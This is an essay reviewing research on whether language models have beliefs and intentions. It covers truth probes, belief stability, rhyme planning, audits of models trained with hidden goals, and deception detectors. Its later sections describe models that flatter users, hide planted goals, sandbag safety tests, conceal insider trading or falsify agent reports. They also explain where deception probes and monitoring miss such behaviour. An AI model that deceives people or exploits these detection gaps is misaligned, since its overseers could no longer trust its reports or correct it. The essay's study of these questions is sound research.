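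There is some evidence that predicting the next word can lead a network to track more than the next word. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), language models read long sequences of symbols generated by processes with hidden states. An ideal observer would keep a running estimate of how likely each hidden state is. Engineers call this estimate a belief state. Linear probes generally recovered it better than the forecast of the next symbol alone would allow, and across 40 processes the size of the advantage tracked what theory predicts. But a belief state in this sense is only an estimate about the source of the symbols, so finding one doesn't show that a model believes a claim such as "Paris is in France."

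### Four conditions for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose that an internal state is belief-like to the extent that it meets four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The easiest way to see why they include all four is to look at states that meet only three.

Accuracy requires the state to mark most truths as true and most falsehoods as false, on questions where we expect the model to know the answer. We require this because true beliefs should help explain why the model does its tasks well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, since a model trained on misinformation could reasonably believe falsehoods. But reasonableness is harder to test and explains less of the model's success. Suppose a network writing a fantasy novel has a state that marks what is true in the story. The state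 could be consistent, work for every subject in the book and guide each new sentence. It would fail only on accuracy, but "pretence" would describe it better than "belief".

A state is coherent if its verdicts are logically consistent. If it marks a sentence as true, it should mark the negation as false. It should give the same verdict on "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and its verdict on "A and B" should be consistent with its verdicts on A and on B. Without coherence, we couldn't say what the model's view was. We can also test coherence without knowing the right answer. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a believer shouldn't be confident that it is both even and odd. A state that ignored the word "not" would be incoherent, even if it were accurate on simple affirmative sentences about every subject and the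 model used it to answer questions.

Uniformity requires that researchers can read the state in the same way whatever the subject. A network might use one direction for facts about cities and another for facts about numbers, and be accurate and coherent about both. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a network would have beliefs in some sense, but not a single representation of belief. Fodor would probably not have given up on belief because it had two realizers. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic condition. We want to check a method on questions we can answer and then apply it to questions we can't, which works only if the network represents both kinds in the same way. Failing this condition is therefore stronger evidence about our ability to find a belief than about whether there is one.

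The last condition, use, is that the model relies on the state in the way a believer would. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate it with an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. His nephew can reverse the tips to make forecasts that are accurate, consistent and work for every stock. But the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts, because he buys shares based on his own tips. Similarly, a probe can turn information in a network into good answers that the network itself doesn't use.

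Use is harder to test for belief than for grammar, where Harding has a similar condition. If we change a subject to plural, we know which verb form should follow, but what someone does with a belief depends on what they want as well. An honest model and a deceptive one both do better with true beliefs, but they produce opposite sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest starting with cases where the goal is clear. For example, a user who wants to stay dry in the rain can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the belief.

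### The search for a truth direction

Researchers had started looking for a direction that represents truth before anyone proposed these conditions. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced a method, contrast-consistent search, that needs no labels. They gave a model pairs of statements, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", and trained a probe to give each statement a number between 0 and 1. If p⁺ is the number for the first statement and p⁻ the number for its negation, training minimises

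(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term stops the probe from giving 0.5 every time. The two terms total 0.25 when the numbers are 0.5 and 0.5, 0.16 when they are 0.6 and 0.4, and zero when they are 1 and 0. Because this pushes the numbers towards 0 and 1, we can't use them to measure how confident the model is, even if the probe finds the right direction.

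The method was exciting because it might reveal what a model believes about questions that people can't answer. Its accuracy was often above 80 per cent, slightly higher than that of the models' own answers. Its accuracy was lower, at 62.1 per cent, on GPT-J, the only model in the study with the same basic design as most current chat models.

A probe can bring the formula's total to zero by detecting only the word "not", with an output of 1 for every statement without it and 0 for every statement with it. Such a probe is right only half the time. Burns and colleagues tried to prevent this by adjusting the activations so that the two groups of statements had the same average and spread. When Levinstein and Herrmann applied the method with the same adjustment to simple facts in LLaMA 30B, accuracy was between 50 and 57 per cent. In the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.968 for statements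 without a negation and 0.035 for statements with one, although about half of each group were true.

Better adjustments might hide the word "not", but Levinstein and Herrmann think a more basic problem would remain. The probability that a sentence is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, is also 1, and the same holds for any other property in place of "commonly believed". Coherence between a sentence and its negation therefore can't identify truth, and a probe may learn whichever suitable property is easiest to find. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues made a similar argument in 2023.

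Probes trained on labelled sentences also had trouble with negation. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt a method by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, training probes on sentences about subjects such as animals and cities and testing them on scientific facts. The probes correctly classified 81 to 83 per cent of the facts, but only 37 to 41 per cent of their negated versions. Adding the original facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to between 53 and 60 per cent.

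It is odd that the first probes did worse than chance, but later work by Lennart Bürger and colleagues suggests an explanation. As Friedman and Duede (2026) describe in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Bürger's group found two directions that track truth. One is general, and the other depends on polarity, meaning whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. A toy network with two entries shows what can happen:

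| Sentence | General entry | Polarity-dependent entry | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, true | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Affirmative, false | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Negated, true | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Negated, false | −1 | 2 | 1 |

Training a probe on affirmative sentences doesn't teach it to ignore the second entry. If it adds the two entries, it gets every negated sentence wrong, while a probe that uses only the first gets all four sentences right. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a classifier built by Bürger's group, using layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, reached 94 per cent accuracy on a test set of clear truths and lies. So the early failures don't show that language models lack a general truth direction.

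### Other things a "truth" direction could represent

Even a direction that handles negation may represent something other than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list many alternatives that would fit their data equally well. The table lists some of these alternatives and a few others, each with a case that would distinguish it from truth.

| Possible content | Case where it differs from truth |
|---|---|
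| True and without a negation | "The earth is not flat" |
| Commonly said | A popular misconception |
| Asserted in textbooks | An error that textbooks repeat |
| Likely to be approved | Fair criticism of the user's own essay |
| True in the current text | "Dragons breathe fire", in a fantasy novel |
| Accepted by scientists | A consensus that later evidence will overturn |

Researchers can include most of these cases in their tests, but not the last, because nobody can label a sentence as false while everyone who could check it thinks it is true. Even the label on a simple sentence can be doubtful. One of the datasets that Levinstein and Herrmann used marked "Humans have five senses" as true, which is at least debatable.

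"Likely to be approved" is especially hard to distinguish from "true" in chat models, because their developers train them on people's ratings of their answers. A state that represented likely approval would be accurate on settled facts, since people approve of correct answers to easy questions. It could also be fairly coherent and work across subjects, and the model would certainly have a use for it. It might therefore pass all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions on any data that people can label reliably. The reporter that predicts what a person would conclude about the diamond raises the same difficulty. Researchers can test cases where the approved answer isn't the true one, such as flattery, but this can help only when they know the truth and the raters didn't.

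### Testing the conditions on current models

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four conditions with linear probes on the main stream of activations and on single attention heads, the separate units within a layer's attention. In large models, the probes distinguished truths from falsehoods well. Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did. Coherence was moderate. Training the probes on varied data produced directions that were consistent across domains. The results were most encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes on some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism.

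The evidence for accuracy is the most straightforward. The evidence for use is weaker because steering can work through a route the model doesn't normally take, and the evidence for uniformity is weaker because a probe trained on varied data may combine several different states. Moderate coherence is only weak evidence against belief, since people's beliefs aren't fully coherent either.

Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of the role it plays, and a minimal version of functionalism requires only the core of that role. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that a system that meets this minimal definition has a real mental property, not just a label, though the property may lack much of the richness of human belief.

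Herrmann and Levinstein left open whether a model's beliefs must also be stable over time. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measure a related kind of stability. Suppose a model gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief about Oslo is more fragile, although the two beliefs look equally strong on their own. Dies and colleagues define the stability of a belief P as

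the number of statements x for which Pr(P given x) stays above a threshold ÷ the number of statements x considered

The statements x are all the others in the same domain that the model believes or is undecided about. If there are 200 of them and the probability of P stays above the threshold for 150 of them, P's stability is 0.75. Dies and colleagues estimate each probability by applying a probe to the model's state for a sentence of the form "Given x, P".

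They tested 12 models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. The typical model's average stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.71 for the uses of medicines and 0.74 for the meanings of words. The strength of a belief explained less than half of the variation in its stability. The estimates were almost never exactly coherent, but adjustments of only about 1.5 to 6 percentage points typically made them so.

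To test whether stability matters for behaviour, Dies and colleagues paired beliefs of similar strength but different stability, then had a user disagree with the model three times. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain, the model's support for its first answer moved more, on average, when the belief was less stable. But the differences were small, and in 24 of the 36 they were compatible with no effect. One combination clearly showed the opposite. These results suggest a weak link between the internal measure of stability and how models respond when a user disagrees. Stability is also not good in itself, because a model that never gave up an error would have a very stable belief.

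### Inferring beliefs from behaviour

Everyone who looks for belief in a network's activations assumes some form of representationalism, the view that to believe something is to have an internal state with the right content and the right role. But people worked out one another's beliefs for thousands of years without looking inside anyone's head. Interpretationists, such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, take this practice as their guide to what belief is. They think a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. On their view, no particular internal state has to correspond to each belief.

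In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) turned this idea into an experiment. They gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three domains. The models read a patient's details and considered whether the patient had chronic kidney disease, read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly the werewolf, and predicted the results of social science experiments. For every case, a model answered 16 prompts about the same unknown fact. In three, it judged how likely the fact was, and in the other 13, it made decisions that depended on the fact.

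Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 answers with one number per case, z, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, they assume that

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z

where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). Each prompt has its own α and β, which stay the same for every case, and β must be positive, so that a stronger belief never makes "yes" less likely. This restriction is essential. If any relation between z and the answers were allowed, a single number could encode all 16 answers, just as the serial numbers in the triviality proof encode entire inputs.

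To test the explanation, Smolin and Wilder estimated z for new cases from some of the answers and predicted the rest. They measured how often the predictions put cases in the right order. This score, called concordance, is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ordering. Highly capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower. Allowing two numbers per case instead of one made no detectable difference.

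Some of the decisions looked different but should have had the same answer. Suppose a bet gains two points if a player is the werewolf and loses one if not. If p is the probability that the player is the werewolf, the expected gain is 2p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above one third. Someone who thinks missing a werewolf is twice as bad as accusing an innocent player should vote against the player at the same threshold. Weaker models often set a higher threshold when the choice was framed as a bet. These differences had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model examined this way.

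For the best models, asking for a probability gave more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers together, but lie detectors are still needed. If a model lied consistently in all 16 answers to protect the werewolf, Smolin and Wilder's method would assign it a low degree of belief that the player was guilty. An interpretationist would have to watch it in situations where lying didn't serve that aim. Smolin and Wilder also studied only one-off decisions about yes-or-no facts, and they grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

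I think the two approaches are more useful together than alone. If a model's answers fit a single degree of belief, that is good evidence that there is something for a probe to find, and it gives researchers a value to compare with the probe's output. A probe can show whether the model's internal state agrees with its answers when the model has a reason to lie.

### A log of a model's thoughts

Chalmers wants interpretability researchers to go beyond testing for one belief at a time. His programme, propositional interpretability, aims to explain AI systems in terms of their attitudes to propositions. Its central challenge is "thought logging", or building a system that records another system's most important attitudes as they change. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move would win, then the goal of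 making that move. A fuller log would also record which attitudes were reasons for which others.

No existing method comes close to producing such a log. An ordinary probe has to be trained separately for each proposition, so it can't reveal a belief that nobody thought to test for. Jiahai Feng and colleagues made some progress by using one probe to find names in a model's state, another to find countries and a third to match the names with the countries. This let them read off facts such as "Greg lives in Italy", but their method covers only the kinds of fact they designed it for. Models that reason in writing produce something like a log, but Chalmers notes that the written reasoning often leaves out or misreports what led to the answer.

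Researchers have also tried to edit individual beliefs. Kevin Meng and colleagues changed a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when other researchers prompted it with "Rome has a tower called", it did not name the Eiffel Tower. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, the edit did well on use and badly on coherence. Chalmers compares unstable cases to what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", where a person has no definite belief but leans one way or another depending on the context.

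### Belief or acceptance?

Friedman and Duede doubt that researchers can map internal states to attitudes without much more attention to behaviour. Their main example is Michael Bratman's distinction between belief and acceptance. To accept something is to treat it as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. A defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while she prepares his case. Her acceptance guides what she does, fits with her other assumptions and covers many subjects, so it could meet much the same conditions as a belief.

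Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by changing the circumstances. A belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, while an acceptance can change with what is at stake. The lawyer who accepts her client's innocence in court might not let that client look after her savings. Friedman and Duede argue that current probes are too coarse to detect this difference, and that researchers should observe models across many kinds of conversation, varying the instructions, the prompts, the tools and how much of the earlier conversation is available to the model. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience, that nobody could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather and that we understand what feathers do only because we have watched birds fly.

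Smolin and Wilder's experiment partly serves as such a test, although they didn't design it for this purpose. Their prompts changed how bad each kind of mistake would be, and a single degree of belief still predicted the capable models' decisions well. We would expect this of a belief, since higher stakes should change how much confidence a decision requires, not the confidence itself. But the stakes were only described in a prompt, and a model might accept a claim during an exercise without believing it.

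The objection is convincing against probes used alone, but internal evidence could still be useful if researchers included a probe in the same kind of test. They could raise the stakes while keeping the evidence fixed, then change the evidence while keeping the stakes fixed. If the state labelled "false" changed only when the evidence did, it would look more like a belief than an acceptance.

### Whose belief is it?

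"The model" can refer to a set of trained weights, which may be in use in thousands of conversations at once. It can also mean one conversation, or a persona that the model adopts. These may have different beliefs.

Smolin and Wilder compared the first two. They had two models reason about each case five times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a given case came from which piece of reasoning the model had just written. So the same model can reach different beliefs from the same facts in different conversations, although answers from one conversation usually helped to predict answers in another. These results fit quite well with Chalmers's distinction between lasting beliefs, which a network would store in its weights, and active judgements, which would appear in its activations. It seems natural to say that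 the model believes Paris is in France, but that the belief that the third player is the werewolf belongs only to a particular conversation.

It is harder to tell what a model believes when it plays a persona. Von Klinski and colleagues counted the conspiracy theorist's answer about the Moon landing as a lie because they judged it by the helpful assistant's beliefs. If the persona has beliefs of its own, the answer was sincere. The assistant is also a role that developers trained the model to play, so it may not be the real speaker.

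Language models can keep different points of view apart. If a capable model is told that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red, it answers "blue" when asked what Anna believes and "red" when asked the cup's real colour. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot*, found that the models they studied hold both colours in the same kind of internal state, a shared "slot", and that a separate mechanism selects which one to use in the answer. Moving the state for a believed colour into a question about the real colour, or the reverse, shifted the answer 87 to 95 per cent of the way towards the moved colour, depending on the model. This suggests that the slot itself doesn't encode whose view it holds.

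A probe that read only the slot could detect "blue" without showing whether blue was the cup's colour or Anna's mistaken belief about it. To tell which, researchers would also have to read the selection mechanism. Even then, the prompt only stipulates that the cup is really red, and a model can answer "red" without believing that there is a real cup.

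## What would show that a model intends something

Two people can believe that the 9:15 train goes to Leeds while only one of them intends to catch it. If the train leaves from another platform, she goes there. If it's cancelled, she looks for a bus. The other person may hear the same announcements, but they don't change what he does.

An intention therefore involves more than a belief. The traveller represents an outcome, being in Leeds, and chooses her actions because she expects them to lead to it. When circumstances change, she changes her actions but still aims to be in Leeds.

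Michael Bratman thinks of intentions as parts of plans. A desire is one influence among many on what a person does, whereas an intention settles the matter unless she finds a reason to reopen it. If she intends to go to Leeds, she has to work out how to get there, and she turns down lunch in Bristol because she can't do both. Bratman also separates what people intend from what they only expect. A marathon runner expects to wear down her shoes but doesn't intend to, so if they proved unusually tough, she wouldn't scrape them on the kerb. Similarly, a model's false answer may predictably mislead a user even if the model isn't trying to mislead them.

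### What a mapping to an intention must preserve

Suppose a language model that can use software tools emails a report to Anna, and researchers find an internal state that makes it do so. The state might represent the outcome "Anna has the report" or only the action "send the email".

| Situation | If the state represents the outcome | If the state represents the action |
|---|---|---|
| Email works | Sends the email | Sends the email |
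| Email is down | Puts the report in a shared folder | Keeps trying to send the email |
| Anna already has the report | Does nothing | Sends the email |

An experiment in which email always works can't distinguish these interpretations. The state counts as an intention only if it guides the agent's choice of means across varied situations. If researchers patch in the state from a run where Ben was supposed to get the report, the agent should find a way to reach Ben whether or not email works. Changing what the agent believes about the email server should change its choice of means but not the outcome state. The usual checks on interventions also apply.

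Actions depend on both beliefs and goals, so a wrong guess about one can hide a wrong guess about the other. If an agent keeps emailing while the server is down, perhaps it only wants to send emails, or perhaps it wants Anna to have the report and doesn't know the server is down. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that with animals we can usually guess the goal, such as food or safety, and infer the beliefs from it. With language models, researchers are often unsure of both.

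### Do language models have stable dispositions to act?

Goldstein and Levinstein think a chatbot that mostly produces text could still have goals, since a person who could act only by writing could have them. They cite bargaining games in which an early version of ChatGPT made higher offers after it had played the side that receives them. They find coding agents more striking. These agents break a large task into smaller ones, run tests, and try something else when a plan fails, which is close to what Bratman's account requires.

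Goldstein and Levinstein also list reasons for doubt. Users set the agents' goals, and many agents start each session with no memory of the last. Neither point seems decisive, because an employee can intend to finish a job her manager gave her, and an intention can last only an afternoon.

Instability is a more serious problem, because a small change in the wording of a prompt can change what a model does. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own goals, or that the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its shifting statements might be lies. The second explanation needs independent evidence that the model is lying, since otherwise any inconsistency could count in its favour. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open, but expect it to be easier for representationalists, who can look for the relevant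 states inside the model, than for interpretationists.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues more confidently that language agents, which use sentences to represent what they believe and want, have beliefs and desires on a wide range of philosophical accounts. The main exception is psychofunctionalism, whose supporters may object that such a system's internal make-up is too unlike a human's. A written plan makes part of the mapping easy, because anyone can read the goal, but researchers still have to find out whether the agent acts on it.

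### Planning a rhyme

Poetry is a small test case, because a poet who wants a line to end in a certain word has to prepare for it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written the second line.

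They then inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 poems. The model ended its line with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time, and it wrote different lines leading to the same word. One poem ended with a meadow's "verdant green", and another with shelves of books that were "vibrant and green". This is fairly good evidence that the state for the last word guides the choice of the words before it. But the researchers found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they studied.

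In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use this kind of evidence to define planning. They say a model plans for a word if some internal state causes it to write the word later and to write a context that prepares for the word. Reading the future word from the model's state is not enough to show planning. A probe could predict the next several outputs of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though the task requires no planning.

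The experiments used five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the models completed "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word "accountant", which hasn't appeared yet. The largest model chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that called for it, while the smallest two always chose "a". Removing the features for the planned word made the models worse at choosing "an". Strengthening those features fivefold corrected many earlier mistakes.

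The results for couplets were weaker. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models used the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. But the words the models wrote before it made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original words did. The models seemed to have a target but to do little to prepare for it. There were some signs of preparation in prose, where the larger models more often built a suitable phrase, such as "in the night", when Hanna and Ameisen steered them towards particular words.

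Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, ran a similar test on three model families, with models of up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break. They then replaced the state at the line break with the state from a poem that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time, though with only five pairs of prompts, the true figure could plausibly be between 48 and 78 per cent. In every other model it had almost no effect. Those models kept using the last word of the first line and did not use the rhyme information that could be read at the line break.

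A harder test of planning would force an unexpected phrase into the middle of the second line and check whether the model still ends the line with "rabbit". Even passing this test would show only that the model can hold a goal for the length of a line.

### Looking for a goal that researchers put there

Larger goals are harder to study because nobody has a list of a model's actual goals. One way around this is to train a hidden goal into a model and ask investigators to find it, as Samuel Marks and colleagues did in 2025. Researchers can then compare the investigators' answers with the goal they trained in.

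*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing the regulation of AI, or secretly favouring a particular country, and rarely admitted to it. The investigator, another language model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each version, used whatever extra tool the researchers had supplied, and made ten guesses about the behaviour. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

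The investigator succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which used a helper model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Tools that read or changed the model's activations did less well than the best prompting tools, and steering the model towards honesty lowered success to 22.3 per cent. Some tools produced good evidence on their own, but the investigator misread it or failed to use it, so the low scores reflect the investigator's limits as well as the tools'.

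A correct guess identifies a behaviour, but the behaviour may not come from an intention. A model can flatter users out of something like habit, without aiming at any outcome. The researchers know what they trained the model to do, but not whether it learned a goal or a set of responses to cues. If a model favours a certain country, they could check whether it promotes that country's interests by whatever means are available in a new situation, including means that never came up in training.

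### What a deception probe tests

In the simplest case, the statement "the model is deceiving the user" combines three claims:

1. The model asserts something.
2. It believes that what it asserts is false.
3. It aims to make the user believe it.

Smith and colleagues define strategic deception a little differently. It need not involve an assertion, but the deceiver must want someone to hold a false belief in order to bring about some further outcome. A poker player bluffs to make her opponent fold, and she would play differently if she thought he would call anyway. Because the false belief is a means to an end, whether the deceiver tries to create it should depend on the circumstances.

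They contrast her with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe something, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, that suggests a learned response.

Deception probes don't usually test for this sensitivity to the hearer. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. They tell a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then insert the same factual sentence as its reply in both cases. They train a linear probe to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. They leave out the last five tokens so that the probe can't learn whether the sentence turns out to be true instead.

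| Part of the claim | What the probe tests | What its users assume |
|---|---|---|
| The model asserts something | Nothing | The sentence is a sincere assertion and not part of a game |
| It believes this is false | Nothing directly | The model knows the truth and hasn't changed its mind |
| It aims to make the user believe it | Whether its state resembles the state of a model told to act deceptively | The same state occurs in uninstructed deception and guides what the model says |

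In the 2025 study, a probe trained on simple facts scored above 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, on scenarios such as concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety tests. But when Natarajan and colleagues applied the same default instructions to Gemma 2 9B, the average score over ten datasets was 0.689. Scores ranged from 0.984 down to 0.374, with the lowest on a dataset that put the model under pressure to contradict facts it had learned.

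They also found that the choice of instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in the probes' performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5 per cent. They take this as a sign that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than the content of what the model says. The figures are evidence against the probes depending on particular facts. However, the training examples contain only role-play of a deceptive person, which is not the same as trying to deceive someone.

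Choosing the best instructions for each dataset after the fact raised the average to 0.797. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that developers should decide which kind of deception worries them and use a probe designed for it. Probes trained on a dataset's own examples scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore separated the examples in those nine, but either the separating direction differed between datasets or each dataset had its own shortcuts.

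A probe can also score well without access to the deceiver's internal state. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a score of 0.979 for detecting falsification by agents running on Gemini. The probe's input was activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, which processed a record of what the Gemini agents had done. The signs of falsification must have been in that record, so the probe could at most have detected Gemini's intention indirectly, from evidence of the agents' actions.

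A detector can also be less useful than high scores of this kind suggest. The *AgentDecept* probe caught 56.8 per cent of the falsifying runs at a threshold that flagged 2 per cent of harmless turns, but only 18.9 per cent at a threshold that flagged 1 per cent. Even at the stricter threshold, a service that handled a million harmless turns a day would get 10,000 false alarms a day.

### Who can label the examples?

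To measure how well a detector works, researchers need examples they know are deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that for strategic deception they don't yet have enough of these, for three reasons. An apparently strategic answer may be a learned reflex, like the dog's whining. The model may be playing a part. And a prompt that seems to make a model lie may instead have changed what it believes.

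Smith and colleagues illustrate role-play with a prompt from MASK, a set of tests that give models a reason to lie. The model plays a secret service agent, and the President asks whether some documents are safe after a possible break-in. Gemini 2.5 Pro said that they were, but it also described itself snapping to attention with a face like a mask, so it seems to have been writing a scene. When they asked it who would probably write prompts like those in MASK, it often answered that an AI safety researcher would.

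The dataset on which the probe scored 0.374 also comes from MASK, so bad labels may explain part of that failure, but perhaps less than they first seem to. Of the models that Smith and colleagues questioned, only Gemma 3 27B, a relative of the model in the probe study, did not rate most MASK prompts as less plausible than real ones.

A changed belief can look just like a lie. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model. Gemini then kept up this identity so firmly that they think its belief about itself had changed. After a MASK prompt, by contrast, telling the model that it could stop role-playing nearly always brought back its usual identity. If Gemini did believe that it was Qwen, its false statement "I am Qwen" was sincere.

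Other researchers have suggested ways round the labelling problem. Kieran Kretschmar and colleagues test for lies rather than deception, so they don't need to establish an aim. Smith and colleagues reply that researchers must still determine what the model believes and whether it is playing a role. They accept that a model's written reasoning can establish an intent to deceive when it includes a plan to do so. But if researchers rely on it for all their labels, they will label deception as honesty whenever the model doesn't write down its plan. Training a belief into a model doesn't solve the problem either, because someone still has to check that the model believes it.

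Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about agents, because an agent can do one thing and say another. If it deletes a file and then reports that the file is still there, researchers can compare what it did with what it said. They would still need to rule out a mistake or a reflex, for instance by varying what the user already knows. Natarajan and colleagues advise using a separate probe for each kind of deception. This makes each probe's task narrower, but each would still need reliable labels. Smith and colleagues grant that detectors trained on simple cases might work on strategic ones, but they object that nobody can currently check whether they do.

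### When a search finds nothing

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company's monitoring found no long-horizon strategic deception. It also reports that the model is more willing than recent Claude models to assert claims it knows to be false when a system prompt asks it to. These findings are consistent, because asserting a known falsehood on request doesn't show a long-term plan to mislead anyone. But they need different evidence, since a few clear examples can show that a model does something, while finding none is weak evidence unless the search was thorough.

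*AuditBench* shows how much this can vary. Using conversation alone, the investigator identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a planted tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that a model does or doesn't have a certain behaviour, and the investigator never reports one that isn't there. If a search finds the behaviour with probability d when it is present, then after one failed search

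probability that it is present = (1 − d) / (2 − d)

The probability falls from 50 to about 6 per cent for animal welfare, but only to about 42 per cent for deferring to users.

Sheshadri and colleagues could measure the detection rate d because they had planted the behaviours. For an intention that arose by itself, d has to account for every way the model might realize it. Suppose there are two equally likely ways, and a probe detects one 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. Its overall detection rate is 50 per cent, so a failed search lowers the probability that the model has the intention from 50 to 33 per cent. Researchers who had tested the probe only on examples of the first kind would wrongly calculate 9 per cent.

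Experiments with planted behaviours give some reason to take this seriously. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on documents that described a behaviour and others on conversations that demonstrated it. In one comparison, tools that use activations raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models trained on documents, but the rate stayed at about 34 per cent on those trained on conversations.

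Some realizations might share no internal state that a probe could find. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that searches through possible moves and often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent could learn to expect these attacks even if the program finds each one through a new search and nothing in it represents the concept of a discovered attack. Smith and colleagues don't think language models are likely to work exactly this way. Still, a pattern of deceptive behaviour could in principle arise similarly, and a probe's failure to detect anything would then be little evidence that the pattern was absent.

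The label on an internal feature isn't enough to show what a model intends. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's methods, features found in Claude Mythos Preview include ones labelled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Such a feature might become active because the model is reading about manipulation, and it might stay inactive while the model manipulates someone in a way the feature doesn't cover. To use its inactivity as evidence of honesty, researchers would have to show that the feature becomes active whenever the model intends to manipulate someone.

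It is easier to show that a particular action did not come from a particular intention. Suppose a model gives a user a false answer, and researchers want to know whether it was trying to mislead the user to win a game. They can rerun the conversation once with a user who plainly already knows the truth, and once with the game already over. If the model understands these changes and still gives the same false answer, it probably wasn't giving that answer to win. It may still have other intentions, including other reasons to deceive.
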